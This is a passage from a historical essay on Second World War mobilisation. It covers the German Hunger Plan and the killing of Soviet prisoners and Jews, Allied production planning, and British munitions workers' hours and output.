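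A sceptic could argue from these cases that organised power protected people and that the legal form of a right hardly mattered. Kreyssig lost even though the law was on his side, and Liversidge stayed in prison after using the courts exactly as the law allowed. Galen won a partial concession without any legal power. The Betteshanger miners broke the law and got their minimum wage back. Coal miners were hard to replace and knew how to act together, so they could strike whether or not Parliament allowed it.

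Soviet workers were at least as scarce, though, and they had no comparable success because they could not organise openly as British miners could. The Betteshanger strike was illegal, but it depended on legal protections that the war had left in place. The miners had a lawful union with elected officials, newspapers reported the dispute even when they condemned it, and MPs could question ministers about the men in prison. A government that had already banned independent unions and a free press could have treated the strike as a crime by a few agitators.

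This reply is limited because organisations mostly use their power for their own members, and the people in greatest danger often had no organisation behind them. The TUC could bargain over miners' wages, but nobody with similar power was bargaining for Liversidge or the others detained under Regulation 18B. Many of the detainees were fascists, and few people wanted to defend them.

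## The view that the goal itself, and who counted, decided the outcome

Captured Soviet soldiers had nobody to bargain for them either. About two million died in German captivity within eight months of the invasion, while German factories were short of workers. Several historians doubt that an intense war effort or a lack of independent courts is enough to explain such deaths. They look at what Germany's leaders wanted from the war and whose lives mattered to them when they planned it.

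Adam Tooze, Christian Gerlach, Alex Kay and Lizzie Collingham have made versions of this argument. Hitler wanted an empire in eastern Europe that would give Germans land and free them from imported food. Given that aim, his government saw the people already living there as either useful labour or unwanted mouths to feed, and it treated Jews as enemies whatever they did. Tooze and Gerlach emphasise shortages of food and labour, while Kay emphasises the officials who did the planning. Collingham describes how governments passed hunger on to people outside the group they meant to protect.

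### The food arithmetic of the Hunger Plan

Germany could not feed itself, and by 1941 it had used up much of its grain reserve. Most of the countries it had conquered were food importers too. Herbert Backe, the most senior official in the food ministry, told Hitler that Soviet farmland could fill the gap. But Backe knew that the Soviet Union had little grain to spare. *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht* (Arnold and Lübbers, 2007) reports that he called Ukraine a "surplus territory", while European Russia as a whole was not one. Soviet industrial towns had grown by many millions of people since the First World War and ate most of what the southern farms could once have exported.

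Backe proposed to cut those towns off. To illustrate his reasoning with made-up round numbers, suppose the south grows 25 million tonnes of grain, eats 17 million and sends 8 million north, where it feeds 32 million people at 250 kilograms each. All the grain is already being eaten, so Germany can't take any without someone going short. If it stops the trains to the north, it gains a surplus of 8 million tonnes by starving the 32 million people who relied on that grain.

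On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, Backe and other senior officials met General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office. The minutes record that Germany could continue the war only if its whole army lived on Russian food in the third year of fighting, and that "tens of millions" of people would starve if Germany took what it needed. Three weeks later, Backe's agricultural staff issued guidelines that described much of the northern population as superfluous. The staff wrote that those people would have to die or move to Siberia, and ruled out sending them southern grain because that would weaken Germany's ability to hold out.

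Kay argued in 2006 that the meeting showed wide agreement among political and military leaders and was as important as the Wannsee Conference of January 1942, where officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews. Arnold and Lübbers reply that the minutes record Backe's demands, which nobody there had to approve. No attendance list survives, and they conclude that two of the men Kay thinks may have attended, the Nazi ideologist Alfred Rosenberg and General Alfred Jodl, were meeting each other that day. Thomas had asked in March whether Germany meant to exploit the Soviet economy or cannibalise it. Three days after the meeting, he was still asking for more oil, grain and industrial output from the occupied land.

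This criticism means that fewer people clearly chose mass starvation, but the main argument still holds. Arnold and Lübbers accept that Backe was acting on Hitler's instructions and point out that Hitler did not need his subordinates' consent. Thomas could argue for production but could not veto the plan.

German forces never carried out the plan in full. Tooze explains in *The Nazi killing mentality* that they had too few men behind the lines to starve 30 or 40 million people. Townspeople slipped out to the villages to barter for food, and the army could not guard every road. Many still died in cities such as Kharkov, and about a million died in besieged Leningrad. The historian Timothy Snyder estimates that the Germans starved 4.2 million Soviet citizens between 1941 and 1944, many of them prisoners of war, who could not leave to look for food.

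### Prisoners who could have worked

In October 1941 almost 5,000 Soviet prisoners died each day in German captivity, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum. By February 1942 Germany had captured 3.4 million Soviet soldiers, and roughly two million of them were dead. Over the whole war about 3.3 million of 5.7 million died, mostly from hunger, cold and disease, though German forces also shot many. Germany had taken about two million prisoners in the west in 1940, and very few of them died.

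Historians disagree about how far the German army intended these deaths. The army captured enormous groups of prisoners, many already exhausted, far from working railways. In 1978 the German historian Christian Streit argued that the army had deliberately failed to prepare for them, while Arnold and Lübbers consider that claim disproved. Poor transport made things worse, but it does not explain why the army's quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, told other officers in November 1941 that prisoners who did not work were to starve.

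Rosenberg, by then minister for the occupied eastern territories, complained about the deaths to Wilhelm Keitel, head of the armed forces high command. The US government published his letter of 28 February 1942 as *Rosenberg Letter to Keitel Concerning Maltreatment of USSR Prisoners of War* (1946). He wrote that local people had been willing to feed the prisoners, but that most camp commanders had forbidden it. Guards shot men too weak to keep marching. Some camps had no shelter, and the prisoners had no tools to dig holes for themselves.

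Rosenberg objected mainly because the deaths were hurting Germany. Typhus had spread from the camps to German soldiers and civilians. Red Army men now feared capture more than death in battle, so they fought harder and killed more Germans. Only several hundred thousand of the 3.6 million prisoners could still work fully, which harmed the arms industry. Rosenberg had rivals in the army and good reason to blame them, but his description of the camps agrees with the death toll.

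Germany was seriously short of labour, and the German civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944 as the army took more men. By early November 1941 Hitler had decided to use Soviet prisoners in war industry, while they were still dying in huge numbers. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor Soviet POWs January 1942 through May 1945* states that he authorised better treatment in January 1942, once the war had stalled. The Nuernberg Military Tribunal's *Translation of Document NI-5222* shows that by early February a regional labour office was writing to the Ruhr coal mines about prisoners the mines might use and about deaths from typhus.

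In March Hitler put Fritz Sauckel in charge of finding workers. Sauckel went on to deport about 5 million people from the occupied countries, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Fritz Sauckel’s Labor Mobilization Program (April 20, 1942)*. Within a few months, Germany had gone from letting captive men of working age starve to hunting for civilians to replace them.

Being needed improved the prisoners' chances of survival, which fits the argument that governments protect useful people. But of the roughly 3.7 million who were still alive in February 1942 or whom Germany captured later, about 1.3 million died.

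### Killing workers the war industries wanted

The SS, which ran the concentration camps, had expected to use Soviet prisoners itself. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the army agreed to send it 350,000, but most died before they arrived. On 26 January 1942 Heinrich Himmler told the inspector of the camps to expect 100,000 Jewish men and up to 50,000 Jewish women in their place. On 3 March he moved the camps under the SS's main economic office as part of a drive to use prisoners in arms production. The Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte links this drive to the failure of Germany's plan for a short war.

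These orders did not stop the killing. In 1942 and 1943 the SS murdered about 1.5 million Jews at Bełżec, Sobibór and Treblinka, and kept very few prisoners alive to work. At Auschwitz it selected some arrivals for labour and gassed the rest, including nearly all the children and old people.

German officials knew they were destroying a workforce. In November 1941 Hinrich Lohse, who governed the occupied Baltic states and part of Belarus, asked Rosenberg's ministry whether he should kill all Jews regardless of economic needs, such as the army's demand for skilled men in its workshops. The ministry answered in December that economic considerations should not count. Two months later the same ministry deplored the waste of Soviet prisoners.

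General Curt von Gienanth, the military commander in occupied central Poland, protested in September 1942 that the deportation of Jews was stopping war work. Jews made up about 300,000 of the roughly one million industrial workers there, and a third of the Jewish workers were skilled. He wanted time to train replacements, but did not object to removing the Jews eventually. Gienanth soon lost his command. In October Himmler agreed to keep some Jewish armaments workers in camps under SS control, but said Hitler wanted them to disappear one day as well.

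The need for labour could delay the killing of Jewish workers for months or years, but it gave them no lasting protection. The Łódź ghetto made uniforms for the army and lasted until August 1944, when the Germans sent most of its remaining inhabitants, about 70,000 people, to Auschwitz. In the Lublin district, though, SS and police units shot about 42,000 Jewish forced labourers in two days in November 1943. Revolts at Treblinka and Sobibór had alarmed Himmler, and he gave up the workers' output rather than risk another uprising.

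### What Germany got from the countries it occupied

German and Japanese leaders had expected to take over conquered economies intact. Harrison notes that incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered, which made resources harder to extract. In an essay for Broadberry and Harrison's 2020 collection, the historian Hein Klemann compares regions by how much Germany obtained from them and how many people died there. The contributions below are in Reichsmarks (RM) and cover 1938 to the end of 1944.

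| Region | Contribution per head | Non-Jewish civilian deaths, share of population | Jewish civilian deaths | All deaths, including soldiers, share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | RM 1,170 | 0.6% | 214,000 | 1.3% |
| Czech lands (deaths for all Czechoslovakia) | RM 1,019 | 0.4% | 277,000 | 2.4% |
| Balkans | RM 420 | 3.1% | 138,000 | 5.9% |
| Eastern Europe | RM 90 | 6.7% | 4,222,000 | 14.0% |

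The eastern death rates cover a population about twice as large as the one used to calculate the contribution figure, so they probably include people who never lived under German occupation.

Germany got 13 times as much in contributions per head from the west as from the east. Eastern Europe's poverty explains part of the difference, but output per head in the west had been only about twice as high before the war. The contributions leave out forced labour and unpaid plunder, worth about RM 25 billion across occupied Europe. Even if all of that had come from the east, the eastern figure would rise only to about RM 325 per head.

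Klemann explains that the occupiers mostly left western factories running and paid them with money taken from the occupied countries' treasuries and central banks. In the east, armies lived off the land, fought over the same regions repeatedly, and destroyed what they could not carry when they retreated. Officials also refused rations to people who were not productive for Germany. Most of these people survived, so Klemann infers that they grew or traded a good deal of food in secret.

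Putting Germans first also lost Germany some of the production it had conquered western Europe to get. The occupied economies together were about twice the size of Germany's, yet they supplied only 28.6 per cent of what Germany spent on the war, even counting plunder and forced labour. France contributed RM 955 per head and the Netherlands RM 1,667. If France had matched the Dutch rate, the occupied countries' share would have reached about 36 per cent. But German leaders kept scarce coal and raw materials for Germany, so French factories could not deliver. When the Germans tried to take French and other western workers instead, two young men went into hiding for every one they caught.

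Klemann concludes from the Czech figures that racism mattered less than a region's productivity and its distance from the fighting. Nazi racial theory ranked Czechs below western Europeans, but the Czech lands produced coal, steel and machinery far from the front, and their official rations were the highest in occupied Europe. Non-Jewish civilians there died at a slightly lower rate than in the west. This is good evidence that racial rank did not decide everyone's fate, but it does not apply to Jews, who accounted for about three-quarters of all Czechoslovak deaths. The Germans murdered most of the Jews in the Czech lands, although they lived in the same productive region, equally far from the front.

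### Whether shortage or ideology drove the killing

Gerlach and Tooze argue that food shortages affected when and how fast the Germans killed. In the spring of 1942 the regime cut German civilians' rations, and Backe then demanded grain from occupied Poland. In July Himmler ordered the SS to finish removing the Jews of central Poland by the end of the year. In August the governor there, Hans Frank, remarked to his officials that their new food plan condemned 1.2 million Jews to death by hunger. This sequence fits the idea that food shortages sped up a programme of murder that had already begun.

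Other historians reply that a shortage does not determine whom a government starves. Ulrich Herbert argued in the 1990s that Nazi ideology came first, and that officials found economic reasons for killing people they had already decided to exclude. Christopher Browning's work on the Polish ghettos gives this some support. In 1940 and 1941, faced with the same shortage, some German administrators wanted to let the inhabitants starve, while others wanted to feed them enough to work and pay for their own food. Those who favoured work often got their way locally, until leaders in Berlin chose to kill the inhabitants.

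The deportation of the Jews of Rhodes is even harder to explain by economic need. In July 1944, with German armies retreating on every front, the occupiers shipped more than 1,700 people from the island to mainland Greece and sent them on by train to Auschwitz. The journey used scarce transport and saved very little food.

The two sides partly answer different questions. Food and labour shortages help explain why the Germans killed so many Polish Jews in the summer of 1942 and why they treated Soviet prisoners better that year. The shortages do not explain why the Germans kept targeting Jews when labour became scarcer than food. With more food and a quick victory, far more Soviet prisoners might have lived, but there is little reason to think that the regime would have spared the Jews.

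### One overriding objective or two

If victory had overridden every other goal in Germany, the regime would have kept people alive whenever it needed their labour. It sometimes did so for a while, as in Łódź, but not in Lohse's territory or at Lublin. Germany seems to have had two objectives of similar weight, winning the war and remaking Europe by race, and neither always came first.

Nazi leaders saw murdering Jews as part of fighting the war, because they believed that Jews had caused Germany's defeat in 1918 and were now directing its enemies. A false belief of this kind could lead even a government that cared only about victory to commit terrible crimes. But it does not easily explain why the regime wanted to clear eastern land for German settlers. Settlement was one of the things the regime wanted victory for, and pursuing it gave local people strong reasons to resist.

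If the regime's real objective was a racial empire and victory was only the means, Germany was more single-minded than it looks, and much of the killing was part of the goal itself. If the objective was victory, the killing diverted trains, guards and workers from it. Either way, the number of people Germany killed is a poor measure of what intense mobilisation does to a society. In 1941, when Backe drew up his plan to starve tens of millions of people, Britain was spending about as large a share of its income on the war as Germany, but had no such plan.

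German civilians are better compared with British civilians, because both governments wanted to keep their own civilians alive and working. The Soviet home front fits the argument less well, since even defence workers starved there.

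## Could one priority rank a whole economy?

Germany's leaders may have had two conflicting objectives, but American officials in 1942 had one. *Defensive War*, part of an official history of the American war administration, calls the national purpose after Pearl Harbor "as clear and dominant as can be found" anywhere in history. Yet within months, agencies that shared this purpose were taking steel, valves and aluminium from one another, and production lines were stopping for lack of parts. Putting the war first settled the choice between a tank and a family car, but not whether the next ton of steel should go into a tank, a ship or a locomotive.

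### How every order became urgent

The government began with priority ratings. *The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how the system worked and then stopped working. Each rating combined a letter, A, B or C, with one of ten grades, and A-1 was the highest.

An official who rated a contract A-2 risked blame if the goods arrived late, but lost nothing by rating it A-1. Contractors could also rate the orders they sent to their own suppliers, and they too had good reason to choose the top grade. In November 1941, with nearly everything rated A-1, the government split that grade into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j. Those grades became crowded too, so officials added AA and then AAA ratings above them.

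Ratings also did not specify a quantity or a date. Every three months, a War Production Board committee divided up the expected supply of each material, but the officials who issued ratings exceeded its totals, and ratings never expired. A top rating became known in Washington as a "hunting license" because it let a firm look for steel that might not exist. In June 1942, as many as 130,000 applications for ratings arrived in one week.

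By the middle of that year the agencies had signed more than $100 billion of new war contracts, and *Defensive War* lists some of the results of this overload. Merchant ships took steel from the navy, and synthetic rubber plants took valves from escort ships. Locomotive works switched to tanks although the country needed locomotives more. HistoryNet mentions aircraft without spark plugs and warships without watertight hatches. According to *Full Tide of War*, another part of the official history, some shipyards held steel that they could not use for 18 months while the navy urgently needed escorts to fight submarines.

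### The feasibility dispute

The War Production Board had a small Planning Committee under the economist Robert Nathan. Simon Kuznets, who led its analysis, asked how much the whole economy could produce in a year and how much of that could be war goods.

The Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946) show the committee using such estimates from its first meeting, in February 1942. It thought the country could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105 billion to $110 billion. Wanek (2026), in *Arsenal in Transition*, puts the cost of Roosevelt's production goals for 1942 at $50 billion to $55 billion, and the Board added up the services' programmes and got about $60 billion. Actual production exceeded the committee's estimate by about 10 per cent, so the economists were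 slightly too cautious but much closer than the services.

In August Kuznets completed a longer analysis that also covered 1943. The services wanted about $92 billion of munitions and construction that year, or $97 billion including work left over from 1942. Kuznets thought $75 billion was feasible. (Other accounts put the services' demands at $110 billion or $115 billion, probably because they count more kinds of spending.) He also pointed out that no single organisation was responsible for the whole programme. Each procurement agency set its own goals without considering what the others would need.

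General Brehon Somervell, who ran the army's supply services, rejected the analysis. According to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the navy's head of procurement and the under secretary of war sided with him. The committee's minutes give Somervell's case only as his opponents reported it. By their account, he admitted that the services would probably reach their 1942 goals about three months late, but objected that lowering them would mean recalculating the army's entire supply programme. Thomas Blaisdell, a member of the committee, thought that planning for a three-month delay would mean admitting that the goals were too high.

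The Board accepted, up to a point, the reasonable argument that a demanding goal can make people work harder. But it concluded that impossible goals had become dangerous, because they unbalanced production and seemed to justify factories that the country could never keep supplied. Building those factories used steel that could have gone into weapons.

Cutting everything by the same percentage was not a good solution either. Aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies accounted for about $49 billion of the $97 billion, and Roosevelt had given most of these goals special standing. Kuznets calculated that if they were left untouched, everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion, a cut of almost half. Economists could show that the total was too large, but they could not decide alone which weapons the military could do without.

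On 13 October the Board resolved that the programme "cannot be achieved" and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to revise it. Six weeks later they reduced it from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion. They cut $3.9 billion from equipment for the ground army, $3.7 billion from aircraft, $3 billion from the navy and $2 billion from Lend-Lease. Kuznets was pleased with the reduction but noticed that the chiefs had cut least where production was hardest. The new programme still required the country to triple its output of aircraft in a year and called for more merchant ships than before.

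### Three programmes and too little steel

Ranking can waste materials even when everyone wants the same thing. Suppose an army wants to send 100 tanks overseas. Each tank takes 30 tons of steel, its ammunition 10, and its share of the ships to carry it 20. The three programmes need 6,000 tons, but the mills can supply only 4,200. A tank is usable only if it has ammunition and a place on a ship.

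| Rule for dividing the steel | Tons for tanks | Tons for ammunition | Tons for ships | Usable tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks first, then ammunition, then ships | 3,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |
| Tanks first, then ships, then ammunition | 3,000 | 0 | 1,200 | 0 |
| Ships first, then ammunition, then tanks | 1,200 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 40 |
| 70 per cent of each request | 2,100 | 700 | 1,400 | 70 |

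The number of usable tanks is the smallest of three figures: the steel for tanks divided by 30, the steel for ammunition divided by 10, and the steel for ships divided by 20. Ranking the three programmes in any strict order gives at most 40 usable tanks. Putting tanks first produces all 100, but 90 cannot be shipped if ammunition comes second, and none has ammunition if ships come second. If all three programmes have an A-1 rating, the result depends on whose orders reach the mill first.

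The answer changes if the programmes are alternatives. If three tank designs do the same job, the army should give all the steel to the best one. Most real programmes were partly alternatives and partly dependent on one another. A bomber and an escort ship can both sink submarines, but the bomber also needs fuel that a tanker may have to deliver. Ideally, officials would move steel between such programmes until an extra ton added equally to the chance of winning wherever it went. Nobody could measure that effect, and the right division changed with the course of the war.

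### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

In the summer of 1942 the Board tried to replace ratings with direct control of each factory. Under its Production Requirements Plan, some 30,000 metalworking plants had to report their orders, stocks and needs to Washington, which would tell each plant how much it could buy. Critics thought the plan was too complicated to run from one place. Component makers often did not know which weapons their parts would go into.

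Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who joined the Board that September, designed the replacement. He drew on proposals from the armed services and a group of car engineers, and on Britain's system of steel allocation. British advisers flew over to help. The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan on 2 November 1942. It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and worked as follows:

1. Each claimant agency estimated how much of each metal its programmes would need. There were seven at first: the War Department, the navy, the Maritime Commission, an aircraft unit, Lend-Lease, the Board of Economic Warfare and the Office of Civilian Supply.
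2. The War Production Board compared these requests with the expected supply, and its Requirements Committee gave each agency a monthly allotment.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided the allotment among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor passed part of its share to its subcontractors, who did the same with theirs. An allotment number went with every order and worked like a ration coupon.
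5. The mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the Board.

Firms that sold standard products to many different customers could apply directly to the Board. Anyone who cheated faced a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both.

In the last quarter of 1943, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, when the estimated supply was 15.4 million. The Board allotted 16.7 million, and the agencies passed on 15.9 million to their main contractors. Allotments improved on ratings because an agency that gave more steel to one contractor had less for the others, so it had to choose among its own programmes. An agency could still exaggerate its needs to the Board, as the office that allocated aluminium parts for aircraft did for about two quarters, keeping what one history of the controls calls a "double set of books".

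Civilian supply had its own claimant to request steel before the military had taken it all, but this did not give civilians equal power. In the months before the plan, according to *Defensive War*, military orders sometimes took priority over equally good claims from railways, mines and workers' housing. In December 1942 Nathan suggested an independent civilian agency whose claims would rank equally with the military's. Blaisdell feared that this would weaken the Board, but he also wanted strong leadership for civilian supply, because a drained civilian economy could not do its part in war production. That argument would give more protection to civilian goods that war production needed, such as miners' drills, than to goods such as children's bicycles.

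The plan also did little about shortages of components. A shipyard could receive all its steel and still have no valves. Time's *Business Struggle for Power* describes competition for scarce parts among the programmes for escort ships, aviation fuel and synthetic rubber. The rubber director got only 43.6 per cent of what he wanted. A factory with too many top-rated orders for components filled them in the order they arrived, so the navy could receive electrical equipment for a ship it would not launch for another year while the army waited for equipment it needed at once. During 1943 the Board added a separate system to schedule the production and delivery of critical parts.

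### Whether the plan made the difference

The journalist Eliot Janeway did the most to make the Controlled Materials Plan famous. In a 1951 book he credited it with the rise in American munitions output from just over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Many historians agreed, and the army's official history compared the plan's launch with D-Day. Rockoff himself had accepted this view in 1984.

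Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the yearly totals are misleading. The plan began on a trial basis in April 1943 and became compulsory only in July, when monthly munitions output had already reached 86 per cent of its wartime peak. Kuznets's estimates of war output, which allow for inefficiency in the new industries, rose by only 2.3 per cent between the second and fourth quarters of that year. Statistical tests for changes in trend show that growth in total munitions output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed around the end of 1943, with no acceleration when the plan took effect.

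The metals were no longer very scarce by then either. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, because orders were falling. Agencies and contractors left some of their allotments unused, which would have been less likely if steel had been desperately short. Landon-Lane and Rockoff also reject the view that the plan was a triumph of central planning. It covered far fewer materials than the Production Requirements Plan, and it let agencies and contractors make many decisions that Washington had previously tried to make itself.

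The Planning Committee's minutes support the point about timing. In October 1942, before the Board had announced the plan, Nathan predicted that it would start too late to have much influence on the 1943 goals. Two weeks later he said that material shortages were not holding back munitions production. Nathan wanted the Board to put more effort into scheduling production, so he was not a neutral judge, but he turned out to be largely right.

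The plan may still have had a smaller benefit. Output per hour in the Maritime Commission's shipyards rose by about 12 per cent from July 1943 to a peak soon afterwards, although longer production runs probably explain most of the rise. The study also tests the plan separately from the cut in military goals that came months before it. That cut may have been one reason steel was easier to get by the summer of 1943, in which case the feasibility dispute could have mattered more than the better-known plan.

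Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the mobilisation to the California gold rush. The government offered attractive prices at little risk, and firms and workers hurried to take advantage. Corporate profits after tax rose by about 40 per cent between 1939 and 1942. The comparison helps explain why total output grew so fast, but it explains the mix of output less well. Gold miners all produced the same thing, and the more of it the better, but a weapons maker could not tell from its profits how many landing craft an invasion would need two years later.

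### High targets in British aircraft production

British planners also had trouble matching parts to aircraft. Ely Devons, an economist who worked on planning at the Ministry of Aircraft Production, described their work in *Planning in Practice* (1950). The ministry had to order engines, propellers and other equipment long before the airframes that would use them were ready.

For much of the war, the ministry's programmes called for more aircraft than officials expected to get, in the hope that high targets would encourage factories to produce more. Devons thought this made coordination harder, because factories missed their targets by different amounts. Suppose the programme calls for 1,000 bombers and the factories are likely to complete 800. Ordering engines for 1,000 wastes labour and metal on the extra ones, but an official who orders for 800 may guess wrong and is no longer following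 the same plan as everyone else. The ministry adopted a more realistic programme in 1943.

Devons saw no easy way to divide decisions between the centre and the branches. Officials at the centre knew too little about individual factories to decide everything, but a branch with real authority tended to put its own product first. American agencies behaved much the same way, although they and the British branches were all working for victory.

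### The cost in productivity

The economic historian Alexander Field is less impressed than most by the output of American factories. In his book on the mobilisation, quoted by Econlib, he writes that it took even more impressive quantities of labour and capital, "much of which lay intermittently idle or inefficiently used". Military transport had the same problem. Filling a ship completely could keep it in port longer or bury urgent supplies at the bottom of the hold, even though it seemed efficient.

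Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, finds that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, fell in American manufacturing between 1941 and 1948. Across the whole economy, it grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, compared with 3.3 per cent between 1929 and 1941, after adjusting for unemployment.

Field argues that much of what manufacturers learned in wartime was of little use afterwards. They became very good at building the B-24 bomber and made more than 18,000, but stopped in 1945. Only 742 of the air force's postwar B-52s were built. Car makers had stopped producing civilian vehicles in February 1942 and sent half-finished parts and specialised tools to be melted down. Productivity grew more in railways, shops and utilities, which had received little new equipment during the war.

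The economist Robert Gordon argues the opposite, that factories kept what they had learned and that the war permanently raised productivity. Field objects that Gordon measures 1940s growth from 1940, when close to 15 per cent of workers were unemployed, and that this makes the later growth look faster than it was. Starting from 1941 seems fairer because the economy was nearer to full capacity, though Field still has to adjust for the remaining unemployment.

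His figures compare two peacetime economies, so they do not show how efficiently the country made weapons during the war. Kuznets's estimates are more relevant. He thought that war industries in the first half of 1943 were about 75 per cent as efficient as similar peacetime industries had been in 1939. A government that cared only about winning might still have accepted both this waste and slower growth after the war to get its weapons sooner.

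### Choices that the goal left open

Hayek argued that a peacetime planner would need a complete ranking of ends. The American experience suggests that agreeing on one end is not enough, because planners must also know how much they can produce and how the parts of the programme fit together.

The goal of winning also could not determine how many people should be soldiers and how many should make weapons. In December 1942 two members of the Planning Committee's staff calculated that there would be enough ships to keep about 2.5 million American soldiers overseas by the end of 1943. Adding troops for training and home defence brought the army's needs to 5.1 million. The army planned to have 7.8 million, so about 2.7 million men would be neither fighting abroad nor producing anything. Kuznets and a colleague replied that there might be military reasons to recruit so far ahead. *The size of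 the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) says the feasibility dispute led to a key decision about the size of the forces.

A precise target could still misdirect production. The government set its aircraft goals in numbers of planes, so a small trainer counted as much as a heavy bomber. Blaisdell and the Board's chief statistician, Stacy May, questioned this and suggested measuring weight instead. The number of planes was a proxy objective, easy to count but only loosely related to what the air force could do. Developers face the same difficulty when they train an AI system to maximise a score.

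Weight would have been a better measure, but planners could not have used it to predict what the next campaign would require. The Allies repeatedly had too few landing craft. According to Econlib's account of Field, the navy had shown little interest in them because it expected to capture working ports soon after each invasion. Shortages delayed or prevented several major operations. Churchill complained that the plans of two great empires were "so much hamstrung" by the lack of a hundred or two of these vessels.

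## Did sacrificing welfare produce more weapons?

Landing craft and bombers needed workers as well as steel, and a government could try to get more work out of people by cutting their rest, food or comfort. If that worked, every protection workers kept meant fewer weapons. But if tired and hungry people made less, looking after them helped the war effort. British factories provide the best evidence on rest, because officials lengthened the working week in 1940 and then spent four years trying to shorten it.

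### The seven-day week after Dunkirk

British engineering workers worked long hours from the start of the war. *Hours of Work*, a chapter of the official history of labour in the munitions industries, gives an average of 60 a week for one group of factories in the first winter. On 22 May 1940, days before the evacuation from Dunkirk, the government told its ordnance factories and the army's contractors to work seven days a week. Most ordnance factories ran two twelve-hour shifts, and women worked as long as men. According to a 1942 newspaper article, *Hours of Work in the United Kingdom*, these shifts meant about 73 hours a week in practice, and some works on Clydeside reached 77.

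Output rose at first. British Official Wireless' *Ever-Increasing Momentum* reported a 20 per cent increase at a Midlands tank factory, though an official news service had a strong incentive to report good news. The Otago Daily Times' *British War Factories* (1941) reported a parliamentary committee's finding that working weeks of up to 72 hours had brought a "remarkable increase in output", but that output dropped after a few weeks.

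Long hours were only one cause of that summer's surge. Deliveries of new fighters nearly doubled between April and September, but *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, a chapter of the official history of war production, explains that the Ministry of Aircraft Production also drew on stocks of materials and components. It took parts and workers from other types of aircraft, and so "sacrificed future prospects to current output". This was a sensible choice with an invasion possibly weeks away. But the ministry could use up those stocks only once, so the surge is weak evidence of what long hours could achieve over a whole war.

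### What an extra hour produced

Better evidence comes from the First World War. In 1916 the physiologist H. M. Vernon recorded the hours and output of four groups of workers at a large munitions factory in the Midlands. Most munitions workers earned piece rates, so factories counted their output carefully. Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, analysed 122 of Vernon's weekly records, covering working weeks of 24 to 72.5 hours.

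Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less than the one before, and output peaked at about 63 hours. In one version of the estimate, a worker produces 126.089 units an hour up to 49 hours. For a longer week, the formula multiplies all the hours by 126.089, then subtracts 4.533 times the square of the hours above 49. A 56-hour week is seven hours over, so output is (126.089 × 56) − (4.533 × 7²) = 7,061 − 222, or about 6,840 units.

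| Hours a week | Units a week | Change from seven more hours | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 6,180 | | 126 |
| 56 | 6,840 | +660 | 122 |
| 63 | 7,060 | +220 | 112 |
| 70 | 6,830 | −230 | 98 |

On these figures, someone who goes from 56 hours to 70 gives up 14 hours of rest and produces nothing extra.

Losing Sunday as a day off also lowered output, by about 10 per cent for the same total weekly hours. Pencavel estimates that 48 hours spread over six days would produce slightly more than 70 hours over seven. He also found that women's hourly output fell towards the end of shifts with ten and a half hours of actual work, but never came close to zero, so cutting an hour from a single shift would lose some shells. Very long weeks probably lowered output through fatigue that built up over several days.

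The curve is uncertain for very long weeks because few records cover them. Pencavel also examined 43 women who cut the ends off heavy shell forgings. Their output rose roughly in proportion to their hours, up to 63 a week, though most worked far fewer. But the records omit people whom long hours had made ill, so the real harm may have been greater.

The curve also compares hours only with output in the same week. In *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, Pencavel (2016) considers whether a long week leaves people too tired to work well the next week. If so, a burst of very long hours could raise output at first and then lower it, as the parliamentary committee described in 1940.

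Ministers could learn this at the time, without modern statistics. A government committee on the health of munitions workers had reached similar conclusions by 1918. In 1915 a foreman told the committee that Sunday work gave "six days' output for seven days' work on eight days' pay".

### Why hours came down slowly

In July 1940 Bevin, the minister of labour, advised firms to limit the week to 60 hours, with regular rest days. *Contrast in War Work*, a newspaper report on his advice, reports his warning that a continued seven-day week of 70 hours or more would quickly reduce each person's output. In November he told Parliament that he would not encourage seven-day working because it eventually lowered output and increased absence (Hansard (1940)). Yet two years after his first advice, men were still working more than 60 hours a week in two-thirds of the state's engineering factories, and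 the week reached 70 hours in three of them.

Other ministers were partly to blame. In January 1941 Lord Beaverbrook, the newspaper owner who ran the Ministry of Aircraft Production, asked 129 contractors to promise that work would continue throughout Sundays. He later explained that he had wanted the machines to keep running and that Bevin was responsible for seeing that workers got their days off, but nobody told the contractors this.

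Many workers also opposed shorter hours, because Sunday work paid double. At the ship-repair yards on Merseyside, men were still working every Sunday in the summer of 1942, for a total of 70.5 hours a week. A naval official there thought they slowed down towards the end of the week so that jobs would last until Sunday. The boilermakers' union delegate believed shorter hours could raise output by a quarter, but the unions wanted higher wages to make up for the lost overtime. A shorter week meant more rest but less money, so its effect on workers' welfare was mixed.

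Some workers cut their own hours. In one group of aircraft factories with a scheduled week of 55 to 60 hours, many workers, especially women, worked only 47. Such unplanned absences could disrupt production more than a planned cut in hours. When one member of a riveting squad stayed at home, the foreman had to regroup the others before they could start work.

By September 1943 the ministries had agreed on a maximum of 55 hours a week for men and 50 for women. All the state ordnance factories had complied by June 1944, when demand for some weapons was also easing.

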